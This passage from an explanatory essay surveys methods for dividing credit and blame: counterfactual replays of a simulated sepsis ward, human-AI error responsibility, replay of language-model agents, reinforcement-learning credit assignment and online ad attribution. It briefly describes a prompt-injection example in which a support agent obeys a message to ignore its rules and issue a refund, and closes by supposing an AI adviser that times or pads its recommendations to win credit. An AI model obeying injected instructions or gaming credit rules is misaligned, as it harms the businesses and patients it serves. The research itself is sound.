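These checks support the general pattern more than they support the figures for any one patient, because errors in individual cases can cancel out in an average. The 2023 study included a simpler test, in which six agents moved through a network and the researchers knew the true causal model. Small errors in the agents' assumed behaviour had little effect on the results. A wrong ranking could cause large errors, though exactly reversing the correct ranking caused smaller ones.

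One alternative is to report a range. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) calculates the lowest and highest probability of each counterfactual step across all the causal models that fit. Without further assumptions, the range for our patient is 0 to 100%. The paper adds two assumptions, one of which is that seeing an outcome under one treatment can't make it less likely under another. Vasopressors leave half of such patients with low blood pressure, so a patient who had low blood pressure without them must have at least a 50% chance of having it with them. The chance of being stable with vasopressors is then between 0 and 50%.

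In their own sepsis model, the ranges averaged about 14 percentage points wide, excluding steps that could not happen. That is narrow for one step, but the uncertainty can build up over many rounds. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that their method could use such ranges, though the shares might then no longer add up exactly.

A year later, the same team also accounted for uncertainty in the estimated probabilities. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) explain in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* that one changed dose may appear to prevent a bad outcome under the best estimate, while under other models the data also support, the patient would have done badly anyway. They therefore look for the smallest set of changed actions that would achieve a chosen average result even under the worst model compatible with the data. They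 describe this set as a cautious counterpart to an actual cause.

Whether a change is enough depends on the result we want. In one failed run through a maze, changing one move was enough to avoid a fire in most replays, but reaching the goal in most replays took two changes. By this standard, the override at step 10 would count as enough only if it still worked under the least favourable probabilities and the least favourable assumption about luck.

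### Should the clinician take 73.5% of the blame?

Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using their division to refine judgements of blame. A clinician should be able to predict how a treatment will affect the patient and how they themselves will respond later. But they may be unable to predict how the AI will respond, especially if they have never worked with that version of it. In the worked case, the AI's later responses account for 26.5% of the effect. If we excuse the clinician for that part, they bear 73.5% of the blame for the choice at step 10.

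The principle is sensible and resembles Chockler and Halpern's use of what an agent should have expected. The number is harder to defend because it depends on the same choice of order as the 45.6% and 54.4%, and on the assumption about hidden luck.

It also mixes hindsight with foresight. The 82% reflects everything that happened in the run, including the patient's death, but at step 10 the clinician didn't know what would happen later. A measure of blameworthiness like Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's would compare the probabilities of death that the clinician could have estimated at that point, and the difference might have been small. The experiment also selected actions because they looked very good in hindsight.

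The remaining 26.5% concerns what the AI would have recommended after the override, so it isn't the AI's share of the blame either. Measuring the fault in the recommendation that the clinician accepted at step 10 needs a separate calculation that changes the AI's action. If the AI had recommended antibiotics and vasopressors and the clinician had let that stand, the patient would have received the same treatment as in the override run, so changing the AI's recommendation would also have a total effect of 0.82. The method would attribute the same 0.82 to each party's choice, and it has no rule for dividing it between them.

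### Should the AI have asked for help?

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin assign responsibility without calculating shares. When an AI flags doubtful cases for a human, they compare each bad outcome with what the human would have done alone. An error is "inevitable" if the human would have made it too, and "avoidable" otherwise.

| Type of error | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| Avoidable | The AI and whoever designed the flagging mechanism |
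| Inevitable, and the AI did not flag the case | The AI and whoever designed the flagging mechanism |
| Inevitable, and the AI flagged the case | The human who made the decision |

The middle row rests on their standard that an AI should always consider asking, since asking would have changed nothing here.

They test this on 5,863 chest X-rays, some of which show pneumonia. A strong neural network plays the doctor and a weaker one plays the AI. The combined system made 73 avoidable errors and 85 inevitable ones, only two of which the AI had flagged. The AI and the designer are therefore responsible for 156 of the 158 errors. They would be responsible for only the 73 avoidable errors under a but-for test, which counts an error only if asking for help would have prevented it.

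Qi and colleagues measure the degree of blame for introducing the AI by how much accuracy the whole system loses compared with the doctor alone. The F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, fell from 0.896 to 0.831. Their general formula reduces the blame if the AI saves money or effort. The scheme doesn't divide responsibility between the AI and the designer.

Qi and colleagues' other case study concerns essays by American eighth-graders on whether computers benefit society. Two people normally grade each essay, and the researchers replaced one of them with the language model GPT-4. Agreement with the original grades was 0.478 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so they set the degree of blame at 1 − 0.478 = 0.522. This method counts every departure from the human grades as a fault, even if GPT-4's grade was better. The AI never flags an essay, so the study doesn't test the three categories.

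Qi and colleagues object that Shapley shares can give more blame to whoever contributes more to a task, which may conflict with intuitions about collaboration. They also object that such methods use actual probabilities rather than the standards an AI should meet. The simulated ward illustrates the first objection, because the AI's share of the effect rises with the clinician's trust even though its recommendations get no worse.

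Both objections apply more to the usual choice of value function than to Shapley's rule itself. If the baseline for each party is the conduct we require of it, an AI that meets that requirement adds nothing to the harm and gets no blame, however many cases it handles. Intuition also may not support Qi and colleagues. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes experiments in which one party told another to make money, and the second independently decided to hack banks. Participants attributed more causality and blame to whichever party did the hacking, whether human or AI.

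The flagging scheme is easier to apply when either the AI or the human makes the whole decision than when the AI gives advice. In Qi and colleagues' general model, the human who receives a flagged case also sees the AI's tentative answer, which might mislead someone who would have been right alone. Under the scheme, the AI and the designer are responsible for that error because it was avoidable. But the rationale for blaming them is that the AI should have flagged the case, and here it did. The X-ray study couldn't reveal this problem because the network playing the doctor never received the other network's answer.

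On the simulated ward, the clinician reviews every recommendation, so in effect the AI flags every decision. The clinician might well have chosen vasopressors at step 10 if the AI had not recommended ventilation. To classify the death as avoidable or inevitable, we would have to replay the whole case with the clinician working alone, and we still would not know which decision was at fault. Qi and colleagues leave such sequences of decisions to future research.

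## Replayed runs of software agents and delayed rewards

A software agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a refund system and reading the results. If the tools are ordinary programs, researchers can record a run, restart it from any step and watch what happens. They can rerun the agent itself, whereas replaying a case on the simulated ward required a model of the patient's body and an assumption about hidden luck. This makes software agents about the most favourable setting for dividing credit.

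### Redrawing one decision

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The tool call moves the money, but it only carries out a decision made one step earlier.

Shah's software replays a failed run to find the step that mattered. It keeps everything before a chosen step, has the same model make the decision at that step again, and lets the run continue to the end. The new decision may differ because language models pick their words partly at random. The software repeats this many times and compares the new runs' failure rate with the original failure.

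Redrawing an early step complicates matters because it also redraws every later one. Suppose only step 2 of a three-step run matters, and the model gets it wrong half the time. Restarting from step 1 or step 2 cuts the failure rate from 100% to 50%, because both redraw step 2. Restarting from step 3 changes nothing. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which a fresh decision still clearly lowers the failure rate, and calls it the point of commitment.

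This rule works less well when a failure requires two errors. Correcting either error alone makes the run succeed, so each appears fully responsible and the two effects add up to twice the failure. Correcting one error when the other is already corrected changes nothing, so each appears to have no effect. Shapley's rule averages the two cases and assigns half of the failure to each error.

Shah tested this on an artificial model with a known answer. In a fresh run, each error occurs with probability 0.3, so both occur with probability 0.09. The recorded run certainly failed, which leaves 1 − 0.09 = 0.91 to divide. If we keep one error and redraw the other, the run fails with probability 0.3. Each error's share is therefore

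½ × (0.3 − 0.09) + ½ × (1 − 0.3) = 0.455

The software estimated shares of 0.44 and 0.45 for the two errors, and about 0 for an irrelevant third step. Redrawing from the first error onwards lowers the failure rate by 0.91, and redrawing from the second onwards lowers it by 0.70. Together, these reductions are far more than the total to be divided. The point of commitment would be the second error alone, which identifies the last chance to rescue the run but assigns no blame to the first error.

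Shah validated the method only on artificial models like this one. The demonstrations use mock tools because it isn't possible to reverse a real refund hundreds of times.

### What a fair replay requires

A restarted agent may succeed simply because it got a second try. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) accounts for this with a placebo. The method restores the state before a chosen step, replaces one action and lets the agent continue five times. The replacement's credit is the success rate of these runs minus that of five placebo runs, in which the agent repeats its original action. If the agent succeeds 70% of the time with the replacement and 40% with the placebo, the replacement gets 30 percentage points of credit.

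They used this score to compare 13 language models at repairing 62 failed runs in a simulated retailer's back office. The best model's repairs raised the success rate by 51.3 points. Canale and Soulis note that an effective repair need not correct the earliest cause of the failure, so it may not reveal what that cause was.

The restored state must also match the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, restored 24 saved states several times each. The copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed at random 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files had left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers restored that too, all 24 matched.

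In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) replayed 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. With the declared settings, 42 runs reproduced the original text, database changes and test results. Resetting the random numbers before each interaction raised this to 68. Most of the difference was in the printed text, and some hidden differences did not show up in any of the checks. For example, two reconstructions matched on all three measures, but after the same logout command, an old login token still worked in only one of them.

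Even so, replay is much better evidence than reading the transcript. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted coding agents from intermediate points of failed runs to estimate the chance of success at each step. They also had four leading language models mark the mistakes, and the chance of success did not fall at 66% of the marked steps. Even an obvious mistake may not lower the chance of success if the agent can still recover or if the task is already lost. The newest models also marked mistakes in nearly all the successful runs they read.

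### Faults outside the agent

A replay that varies only the agent's decisions can find causes only among those decisions. *CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) shows how much this can distort the results in simulated payment systems. In one case, a customer's payment for a $24.99 order went through, but the confirmation message was lost and another message arrived out of order. The agent never saw the payment, so it escalated the case, and the merchant lost $28. Repairing either message would have prevented the loss, so Shapley's rule assigns $14 to each. A replay limited to the agent's choices attributes the whole $28 to the agent's failure to ship the goods at once, even though it had no evidence of payment. Across Sharma's test cases, such replays attributed to the agent $114,383.40 of losses that faulty messages had caused.

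Sharma also found that dividing each loss among all the faulty messages took an average of 280.1 replays per case, while finding a smallest set of repairs that removed the loss took 2.3. Someone who only wants to prevent the next failure doesn't need to divide the loss. These agents followed fixed rules, so one replay was enough to test each change. Testing a language model would take many replays per change because its decisions vary.

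### Reading contributions from one transcript

Replay takes more computation when it is used to divide credit among several agents working together. In *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame*, Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) propose replaying the transcript up to the first turn of a removed agent, then having the remaining agents continue without it. The scheme requires replays for many different groups of agents, and Yang and colleagues have not tested it.

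*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) assigns credit without rerunning the agents. A language model traces each point that earned marks in the final answer back through the transcript to the agents that introduced it, passed it on or changed it. The method then finds the smallest groups of agents whose contributions support that point and applies Shapley's rule to those groups.

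Suppose agent B finds the key evidence and agent E writes the answer from it, while agent C only rephrases B's evidence. The transcript might suggest two supporting groups, B with E and all three together. Since B and E are enough, the method discards the larger group. B and E each get half the credit, and C gets none.

The researchers tested this on 50 medical questions that three agents answered together. Calculating exact Shapley values took about 96 calls to a language model per question, and the new method took about 14. Its ranking of the agents had a correlation of 0.814 with the exact one, compared with 0.575 for removing one agent at a time. But the agents had little chance to influence one another, because they worked on separate parts of each question before the system combined their answers.

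One recurring error was missing a second route to the same result, which is a serious weakness for crediting advice. In version 2 of the treatment example, the record would include a recommendation, a prescription and a year of pills, but not the doctor's unused opinion. A division based on this record would probably give the advice 1/2, whereas Shapley's rule gives it 1/6 once we know about that backup opinion and compare the advice with silence.

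### Learning from late rewards

Researchers who train AI systems also have to divide credit for an outcome among its causes. In reinforcement learning, a system takes actions, receives a reward and adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions. The reward may come only at the end. Working out which earlier actions deserve credit for it is called the credit assignment problem, which the computer scientist Marvin Minsky described in 1961.

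Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, reviews 69 papers on this problem for language models. Many agents now take from 10 to more than 100 turns to finish a task. If the task fails and training applies that result to every turn, one wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

A common alternative, temporal-difference learning, updates the estimated value of each situation from the value of the next one. In its simplest form, a final reward affects estimates only one step further back with each run, so the estimate for the first of 100 actions doesn't change until about the hundredth run. Many methods also discount later rewards, which gives more credit to actions that came shortly before the reward. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, object that closeness in time isn't causation. For example, studying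 causes a good grade, while turning over the returned test to see the mark doesn't, even though it happens later.

### Skill and luck

Their main example, SkillLuck, begins with a choice between two branches. On the skill branch, the final action determines whether the reward is 1 or 0. On the luck branch, the reward is 1 or 0 with equal probability whatever the agent does. An agent that acts at random averages 1/2 on either branch, so average rewards alone don't show that one branch rewards skill.

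Li and colleagues take a recorded run and replace some of its actions with draws from a baseline policy. They keep everything else the same, including chance events, until the replay departs from the recorded run, and then draw new chance events. They measure how much each set of replacements lowers the reward and divide the total reduction using Shapley's rule.

Consider a random agent that chose the skill branch and then made the right final move, and use its own random policy as the baseline. If we redraw only the first choice, half of the replays stay on the skill branch and win, and the other half switch to luck and win half the time. The expected reward falls from 1 to 3/4. Redrawing the final move lowers it to 1/2, with or without redrawing the first choice. The first choice therefore gets the average of 1/4 and 0, which is 1/8, and the final move gets 3/8. The same calculation for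 the other possible runs, with the luck branch's reward drawn straight after the first choice, gives these figures:

| Recorded run | Reward | Credit for first choice | Credit for final move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill branch, right final move | 1 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| Skill branch, wrong final move | 0 | −1/8 | −3/8 |
| Luck branch, good luck | 1 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Luck branch, bad luck | 0 | −1/4 | 0 |

The final move correctly gets no credit on the luck branch. Li and colleagues also want the first choice to get more credit for leading to a skilful win than for leading to the luck branch, and they report that no earlier method they examined gets both right. Their method gets both right only on average, because the luck branch's credits of 1/4 and −1/4 cancel out over many runs. In a single run, a lucky win gives the first choice twice as much credit as a skilful one. This is harmless in training,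 which uses thousands of runs, but it matters for a patient who has only one.

### Four demands and a choice of baseline

Li and colleagues list four demands on causal credit:

- **Causal admissibility:** an action that had no effect on the result gets no credit.
- **Causal power:** an action that did affect the result gets some credit, positive or negative.
- **Causal normality:** an action gets more credit if the alternatives against which it made a difference are more probable under the baseline.
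- **Causal effect scaling:** under the same baseline, an action with a larger effect gets more credit.

They offer a proof that their values meet all four, but the values can fail to meet causal power. Suppose a lamp lights if two switches are both up or both down. The agent puts both up, while the baseline policy would put both down. Each choice passes the but-for test, because moving one switch alone would have left the lamp dark. But the lamp would also have lit under the baseline, so the total credit is 0 and each choice gets 0. The proof does not account for positive and negative contributions that cancel.

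The baseline matters here as much as it did for the AI's advice. In a small grid world called DoorKey, an agent picks up a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal in 13 steps. Nearly every step gets a similar amount of credit when the baseline is random behaviour, because one wrong step can ruin the run. If the baseline is instead a policy that heads for the goal but ignores walls, the steps after the door get almost no credit. The credit goes to fetching the key, opening the door and the moves in the first room that the simpler policy would not have made.

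Credit used in training must not lead the system to prefer worse actions. Li and colleagues state a theorem that their redistribution leaves the best policy unchanged. The shares add up to the actual reward minus the reward of a replay in which the baseline chooses every action. That replay doesn't depend on which actions the agent took, so on average, subtracting its reward doesn't change which behaviour training encourages.

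This argument applies only to the total, not to each share separately. In the table, the right final move on the skill branch raises the reward by 1 but its own credit by only 3/4, and the other 1/4 goes to the first choice. If different agents each maximised their own share, as an AI and a doctor might, the theorem would not cover them. The earlier example of an agent blamed more for doing better shows what can go wrong.

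### How well it learns

Li and colleagues added their credits to PPO, a standard training method, and compared the result with ordinary PPO, the older method REINFORCE, and eight methods designed for credit assignment. Some of those eight measure how well later events reveal which action the agent took. Others train a model to predict the reward, then credit the steps where the prediction changes.

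In a 100-step version of SkillLuck without added noise, several existing methods did as well as the new one or better. With random noise added to every reward, the new method beat all of them. In another 100-step task, only the first action mattered, and the noise was ten times the size of that action's effect. The new method succeeded in every run, while REINFORCE succeeded in about 58% of runs and PPO in about 5%.

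The hardest test was a chain in which every step must be right to earn the full reward, while a shortcut at each step gives a smaller reward immediately. Every method started with a record of one successful run. The existing methods had all collapsed by 15 steps. The new method handled longer chains, but only when it also replayed its most informative past runs, and its performance fell as the chains grew. It needed fewer runs than the others but no less simulation overall, because it simulated 16 alternative versions of each run.

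Results on these small artificial tasks show that causal credit can speed up learning when rewards are late and noisy. The method needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state.

### What a longer delay does to the estimate

With a longer delay, more choices and chance events come between the advice and the result. Suppose each day adds an independent random change of the same typical size to a patient's health. The variance of the result then grows in proportion to the number of days. If the effect of the advice stays the same size, measuring it after a year takes about 26 times as many patients as measuring it equally precisely after two weeks.

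Replay can remove much of this noise. Li and colleagues describe a game in which a coin toss pays 100 or nothing and the agent's choice adds 1. If we replay the game with the same toss and the other choice, the payoffs differ by exactly 1 every time. If each choice gets its own toss, we need about 5,000 pairs of games to reduce the typical error in the estimated effect to 1. Replay helps less when the new run diverges early from the recorded one, because random events after that point are drawn anew.

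Computation grows even faster, because an exact Shapley calculation considers every combination of kept and replaced steps, and each added step doubles the number of combinations. Ten steps have 1,024 combinations, twenty have more than a million, and a year of daily decisions has a number that is 110 digits long. Li and colleagues avoid this by sampling combinations and using each one to update the credit for every step. In the long chains, however, random replacements almost always broke the successful sequence, so most replays earned nothing and the estimates became noisy.

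### Advice to a person

Suppose a patient recovers a year after an AI recommended a drug. We could restart the AI from the moment of its advice and see how often it would have recommended the same drug. But we couldn't rerun the year that followed, because nobody can return the patient to that day with the same illness and memories. We also can't resample the doctor's and patient's reactions, because we have no program that produces them.

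Records of the conversation don't make up for this. Zhang proves that text records may not show even whether an action helped or harmed. Suppose half of all patients have an unrecorded trait, only they receive the advice, and everyone recovers. These records fit two cases. If those patients needed the advice and it would have made no difference to the others, its average effect is +1/2. If those patients would have recovered anyway and the advice would have kept the others from recovering, its average effect is −1/2.

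If a language model played the patient, we could run the year many times. This could help test whether people are likely to misread a recommendation, since researchers can check that against real conversations within days. Over a whole year, though, the replays would show only how the simulated patient behaves. One test of the simulator would be whether simulated savers shift their portfolios as far towards an AI's recommendation as employees did in the South Korean pension experiment. But a simulator could match that average and still be wrong about which people would have changed their minds. Unlike in Shah's artificial model, we would have no true answer for any individual to compare it with.

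Early proxy measures are more promising. We could remove nearly all of the delay by recording whether the doctor prescribed the drug instead of waiting for recovery. In the invented trial with 2,000 patients, advice raised the prescription rate from 25% to 50%, and the recovery rate was 40 percentage points higher among patients with a prescription than among those without. Multiplying the 25-point increase by 0.4 predicts a 10-point increase in the recovery rate, which is how much it rose in the trial.

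The prediction works only if the advice affects recovery only through the prescription, and if the extra prescriptions do as much good as the others. If the AI mostly persuades doctors to prescribe to patients who then stop taking the pills, the proxy will overstate the AI's benefit. The Kenyan trial is a reason for caution because the tool improved treatment plans but had no clear effect on treatment failure. A clinic would need to check the proxy against final outcomes in some patients, and check again when the AI or the patients change.

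## Online advertising and credit for a delayed purchase

Online advertisers already try to divide credit for a delayed purchase among the messages that preceded it. Someone who buys running shoes may have seen a video ad three weeks earlier, received an email a week after that, and clicked a search ad on the day of the purchase. The seller wants to know how much each message contributed so it can decide what to pay for the next one. Marketers call this problem multi-touch attribution. Ad platforms can't observe what the same buyer would have done without one of the ads, but they can withhold ads from millions of randomly chosen people and compare their purchases with everyone else's.

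### Three messages and fifty purchases

Suppose a shoe seller sends people a video ad, then an email, then a search ad. The purchase rates in this example are invented:

| Messages received | Purchases per 1,000 people |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Video | 32 |
| Email | 26 |
| Search ad | 20 |
| Video and email | 44 |
| Video and search ad | 32 |
| Email and search ad | 26 |
| All three | 50 |

Of every 1,000 people who receive all three messages, 50 buy shoes, and 20 of those would have bought them anyway. Four common rules divide the credit as follows:

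| Rule | Video | Email | Search ad | No message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-touch | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Equal split | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Removal | 24 | 18 | 6 | – |
| Shapley value, compared with no messages | 17 | 11 | 2 | 20 |

The last-touch rule credits the final message with the whole purchase. Equal split, also called linear or uniform attribution, gives every message the same share. The removal rule applies the but-for test to rates, so it credits the video with the 24 purchases that would be lost without it. The removal credits here add up to 48, although the messages produced only 30 extra purchases.

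Shapley's rule divides exactly those 30 purchases among the three messages. The search ad adds 6 purchases if the other two messages have already arrived and none otherwise. It comes last in two of the six possible orders, so its share is 2. Last-touch gives the search ad all the credit, even though it contributed the least.

### The platforms' own rules

Google used to offer advertisers five fixed rules, which the trade publication AdExchanger lists as last-click, first-click, linear, time-decay (more credit for later ads) and position-based. The position-based rule gives 40% each to the first and last ads and splits the remaining 20% among those in between. In the shoe example, it would credit the video and the search ad with 20 purchases each and the email with 10.

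Google withdrew all its rules for assigning credit except last-click in November 2023, according to its *Advertising and attribution*. It now offers last-click rules and a "data-driven" model. One last-click rule considers all channels, while another gives priority to Google's own ads. If a customer clicks a display ad and a social media post, watches a YouTube ad and then clicks an email before buying, the first rule gives all the credit to the email and the second gives it all to YouTube.

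An older document, Google's *Data-driven attribution methodology*, describes a calculation based on the Shapley value. In its example, people exposed to three campaigns have a 3% chance of buying, which falls to 2% without the first campaign. Google describes this as a 50% increase due to that campaign. As in the recovery trial, a 50% increase means that only one buyer in three bought because of the campaign, provided it deterred nobody from buying.

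The current documentation gives a similar example without mentioning Shapley, and uses each ad's estimated contribution as a weight for dividing the credit. It also says that the models learn from randomised trials. However, dividing all the credit for each purchase among the ads leaves none aside for purchases that would have happened anyway. If we scaled the Shapley shares in the shoe example to add up to 50, the video's credit would rise from 17 to about 28, more than the 24 purchases that depend on it.

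These choices affect spending as well as reports. Google's *About attribution models* explains that the selected rule also affects automated bids for future ads.

### A buyer as a Markov chain

In *Shapley Meets Uniform*, Raghav Singal and three co-authors look for a rule for dividing credit that has a better justification. They model the customer as a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state and, here, on the advertiser's action. In their numerical study, the states are unaware, aware, interest and desire. At each step the advertiser shows an ad or nothing, and the customer moves to another state until they buy or quit. Singal's thesis, *New Analytics Paradigms in Online Advertising and Fantasy Sports* (2020), gives a longer account.

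Singal uses the model to show that the removal rule has the same faults as the but-for test. If either of two ads would be enough for a sale, neither gets credit, and if a sale needs every ad, each gets full credit.

Singal and co-authors want a rule that satisfies Shapley's axioms, but they argue that the ordinary Shapley value doesn't account for what would have happened without an ad. In *Making Sense of Attribution in Online Advertising*, an INSEAD Knowledge article, one of the team describes a customer who already wants a product, searches for it and clicks a paid link. Without that link, the customer might have clicked the ordinary search result just below it. Suppose 90 of 100 such customers buy after seeing the paid link, and 80 would have bought without it. A rule that divides all 90 purchases among the ads credits them with 80 sales they didn't cause.

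Their "counterfactual adjusted Shapley value" therefore compares showing an ad in a given state with showing none. They prove that in the Markov model this value equals an equal split of credit among the distinct steps on a buyer's path, adjusted for what would have happened without the ads. This makes it fast enough to compute for millions of customers.

The adjustment amounts to choosing a baseline, which Shapley's axioms don't specify. Credit again depends on how we group the contributors, too. In one of Singal's networks, a first ad starts the customer on a path and a second ad must then appear at every later step. If the path has five steps, the first ad gets 1/2 of the credit when we count each ad as one contributor, but 1/5 when we count each ad in each state separately. Singal prefers to count them separately because the same ad can have different effects on someone who has never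 heard of a product and someone about to buy it.

The Markov assumption is strong because it implies that someone who has ignored ten ads has the same prospects as someone who has seen one, unless the modeller puts them in different states. The team showed that the method works on large datasets by applying it to several million customer paths. But if a platform shows ads mainly to keen buyers, customers who saw no ad are a poor guide to what the others would have done without one.

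### Fifteen experiments, then 663

*A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and Bhargava, 2023; first published in 2019) examines how much this kind of confounding matters. Researchers at Northwestern University and Facebook compared estimates from ordinary records with the results of 15 randomised American experiments on Facebook. The record-based methods generally overestimated the ads' effects. In half of the experiments, every method's estimate of the percentage increase in purchases was wrong by a factor of three.

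*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) addressed the possible objection that the researchers needed better data and newer methods. It tried both on 663 large experiments run between November 2019 and March 2020. The typical experiment lasted 30 days and involved about 7.3 million people.

Each experiment randomly assigned each person in the target audience to a test group or a control group. Facebook sells ad space by auction, and the advertiser's ad entered the auctions for both groups. If the ad won an auction for someone in the control group, Facebook showed that person the runner-up's ad instead. The control group therefore saw what they would have seen without the campaign.

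The researchers then set the control group aside, as if the advertiser had run an ordinary campaign. Typically, about 77% of the test group saw the ad. The researchers tested whether comparing these people with the other 23%, after adjusting for differences between them, could reproduce the experimental result.

They had more than 5,000 facts about each person, including age, interests, recent online activity and Facebook's own prediction of whether the person would respond. One method, matching, compared people who had similar estimated chances of seeing the ad. The other, double machine learning, predicted both who would see the ad and who would buy, then looked for a relationship in what the predictions had not explained. The table shows the median lift, which is the percentage increase due to the ads among people who saw them:

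| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page views and other early steps | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Adding to a basket and other middle steps | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Purchases and other final steps | 5% | 24% | 64% |

If the ads deterred nobody from buying, a 5% lift means that about 5% of the buyers who saw the ads would not have bought without them. With the 64% lift that matching suggested, that share would be 39%.

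Richer data didn't solve the problem because the platform decides moment by moment who sees an ad. That decision depends on whether a person is online, which other advertisers are bidding, and the platform's estimate of how likely the person is to act. But Facebook had recorded most of the 5,000 facts before the campaign began. Gordon and colleagues think an accurate adjustment would need details of every auction, which platforms rarely keep because there are billions of auctions a day. The errors were smaller for campaigns aimed at new customers than for those aimed at people who had probably dealt with the advertiser before.

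Small effects are also hard to detect. Google's *About data-driven attribution* recommends at least 200 purchases or other conversions a month for its model. If ads raised conversions by 5%, they would account for about 10 of the 200, but such a total typically varies by about 14 through chance alone. Google can use pooled data to help, but one small advertiser can learn little from its own records alone.

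### Correcting daily credit with experiments

*Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019) points out that most firms still don't, or can't, use experiments to measure their ads' effects. The experiments that firms do run usually measure the effect of a whole campaign, but advertisers want to divide credit among particular ads.

Amazon's solution combines experiments with attribution rules. *Amazon Ads Multi-Touch Attribution* (Lewis, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2025) begins with an example in which last-touch attribution credits a campaign with 1,000 purchases, but an experiment shows that the campaign caused only 900. Multiplying last-touch credit by 0.9 then gives a corrected estimate for similar campaigns that had no experiment.

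The full method uses several attribution rules and learns which mixture best predicts the experimental results. Suppose the best weights are 0.6 for last-touch and 0.4 for a machine-learning model. A customer sees an ad meant to build awareness, then a product ad, and buys. Last-touch gives the two ads 0 and 1, while the model gives them 0.3 and 0.7:

Awareness ad: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12
Product ad: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88

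The experiments can show that credits like these add up to the right totals for campaigns, but not that 0.12 and 0.88 are right for this customer, because a different division among individual customers could give the same totals. Lewis and colleagues aim to help advertisers compare kinds of ads, and accurate totals matter much more for that than accurate shares of one purchase.

Two papers take a similar approach. *Attributed, But Not Incremental* (2026) uses attribution for daily measurement, because experiments are too slow, costly and noisy to guide every decision, and uses experiments to correct it. *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* (2026) proposes withholding ads from a random part of every audience, so that experimental evidence builds up during normal business. A model trained on that evidence then predicts the ads' effects on individuals.

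The second paper also addresses sales that an ad merely moves from one place to another. If an ad persuades someone to buy shoes from one website instead of another shop selling the same brand, the website records a new sale, but the brand sells no more shoes. Comparing total sales in randomly chosen groups avoids counting this as a gain because it includes purchases wherever they happen.

### Paying for credit changes what people do

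The rule for dividing credit can also affect the ads themselves, because the publishers that show them, such as websites and social networks, can change their behaviour to earn more credit. *Attribution and Compensation Design in Online Advertising* (Huang, 2024) gives an example with two equally large groups of users. Everyone in group A will buy with or without an ad. In group B, half will buy if they see an ad, and nobody will buy otherwise.

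The publisher can tell the groups apart and the advertiser can't. The advertiser uses last-touch attribution, this publisher's ad always comes last, and the advertiser bids $4 multiplied by the proportion of viewers who buy:

| Who sees the ad | Credited purchase rate | Next bid | Extra purchases per 100 viewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A only | 100% | $4 | 0 |
| Both groups | 75% | $3 | 25 |
| Group B only | 50% | $2 | 50 |

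The publisher earns the highest bid by showing the ad only to people who would buy the product anyway. This also makes the advertiser's data misleading, because the ad appears to work perfectly.

*Beyond the Last Touch* (Berman, 2015) analyses two problems with paying publishers for sales. If the advertiser pays publishers for each sale without dividing credit, each publisher can benefit from ads that others show, so it shows too few of its own. Last-touch credit makes publishers compete to show the final ad before a sale, which can encourage useful effort. But when some customers would buy anyway, it also encourages publishers to find those customers and show them ads. In Berman's model, paying by Shapley value is then more profitable for the advertiser over a wide range of conditions.

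Berman found signs of the same behaviour in a British car-rental campaign that reached more than 13 million people. Among people who had visited the company's website without booking, those who later saw ads from two or more publishers were hardly more likely to book than those who saw none. The advertiser changed its budget after Berman estimated each publisher's Shapley value, and its cost per customer fell substantially. This evidence didn't come from a randomised experiment, so it has the weakness that Gordon and colleagues found.

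*Beyond the Last Touch* (Berman, 2018), a later version of the paper, shows that last-touch attribution can make advertisers overvalue some ads and buy too many, even when publishers have no private information. In that model, for an advertiser running ads on both publishers, at least one of the Shapley value and no attribution is always as profitable as last-touch or more so.

Huang reaches a different conclusion with a model in which publishers use what they know to choose who sees an ad. The best scheme in this model pays a publisher only if a customer buys after seeing the ad on that publisher alone. If several publishers showed the ad to the same person, it was probably cheap for each of them to show, so the advertiser needn't pay much for it. Huang estimated the model using an experiment with random bids to two large publishers. In simulations, this scheme increased the advertiser's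 return on investment by roughly 20–40% compared with standard rules. First-touch and last-touch also earned the advertiser more than equal split or the Shapley value, because they pay only one publisher, rather than all of them, when several showed the ad.

The rule that best measures contributions may not be the best way to pay for them. Huang's scheme gives nobody credit when two ads were both needed, so it would be absurd as a description of who caused a sale. It works as a payment scheme because of how publishers respond to it.

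The same incentives would apply to an AI adviser whose owner earned money for each credited outcome. Under last-touch, the AI would do best by waiting until a doctor had nearly decided on a drug and then recommending it. Under equal split, it could gain credit by sending extra messages. In the shoe example, a second email would raise the emails' combined share from 1/3 to 1/2 even if nobody opened it.

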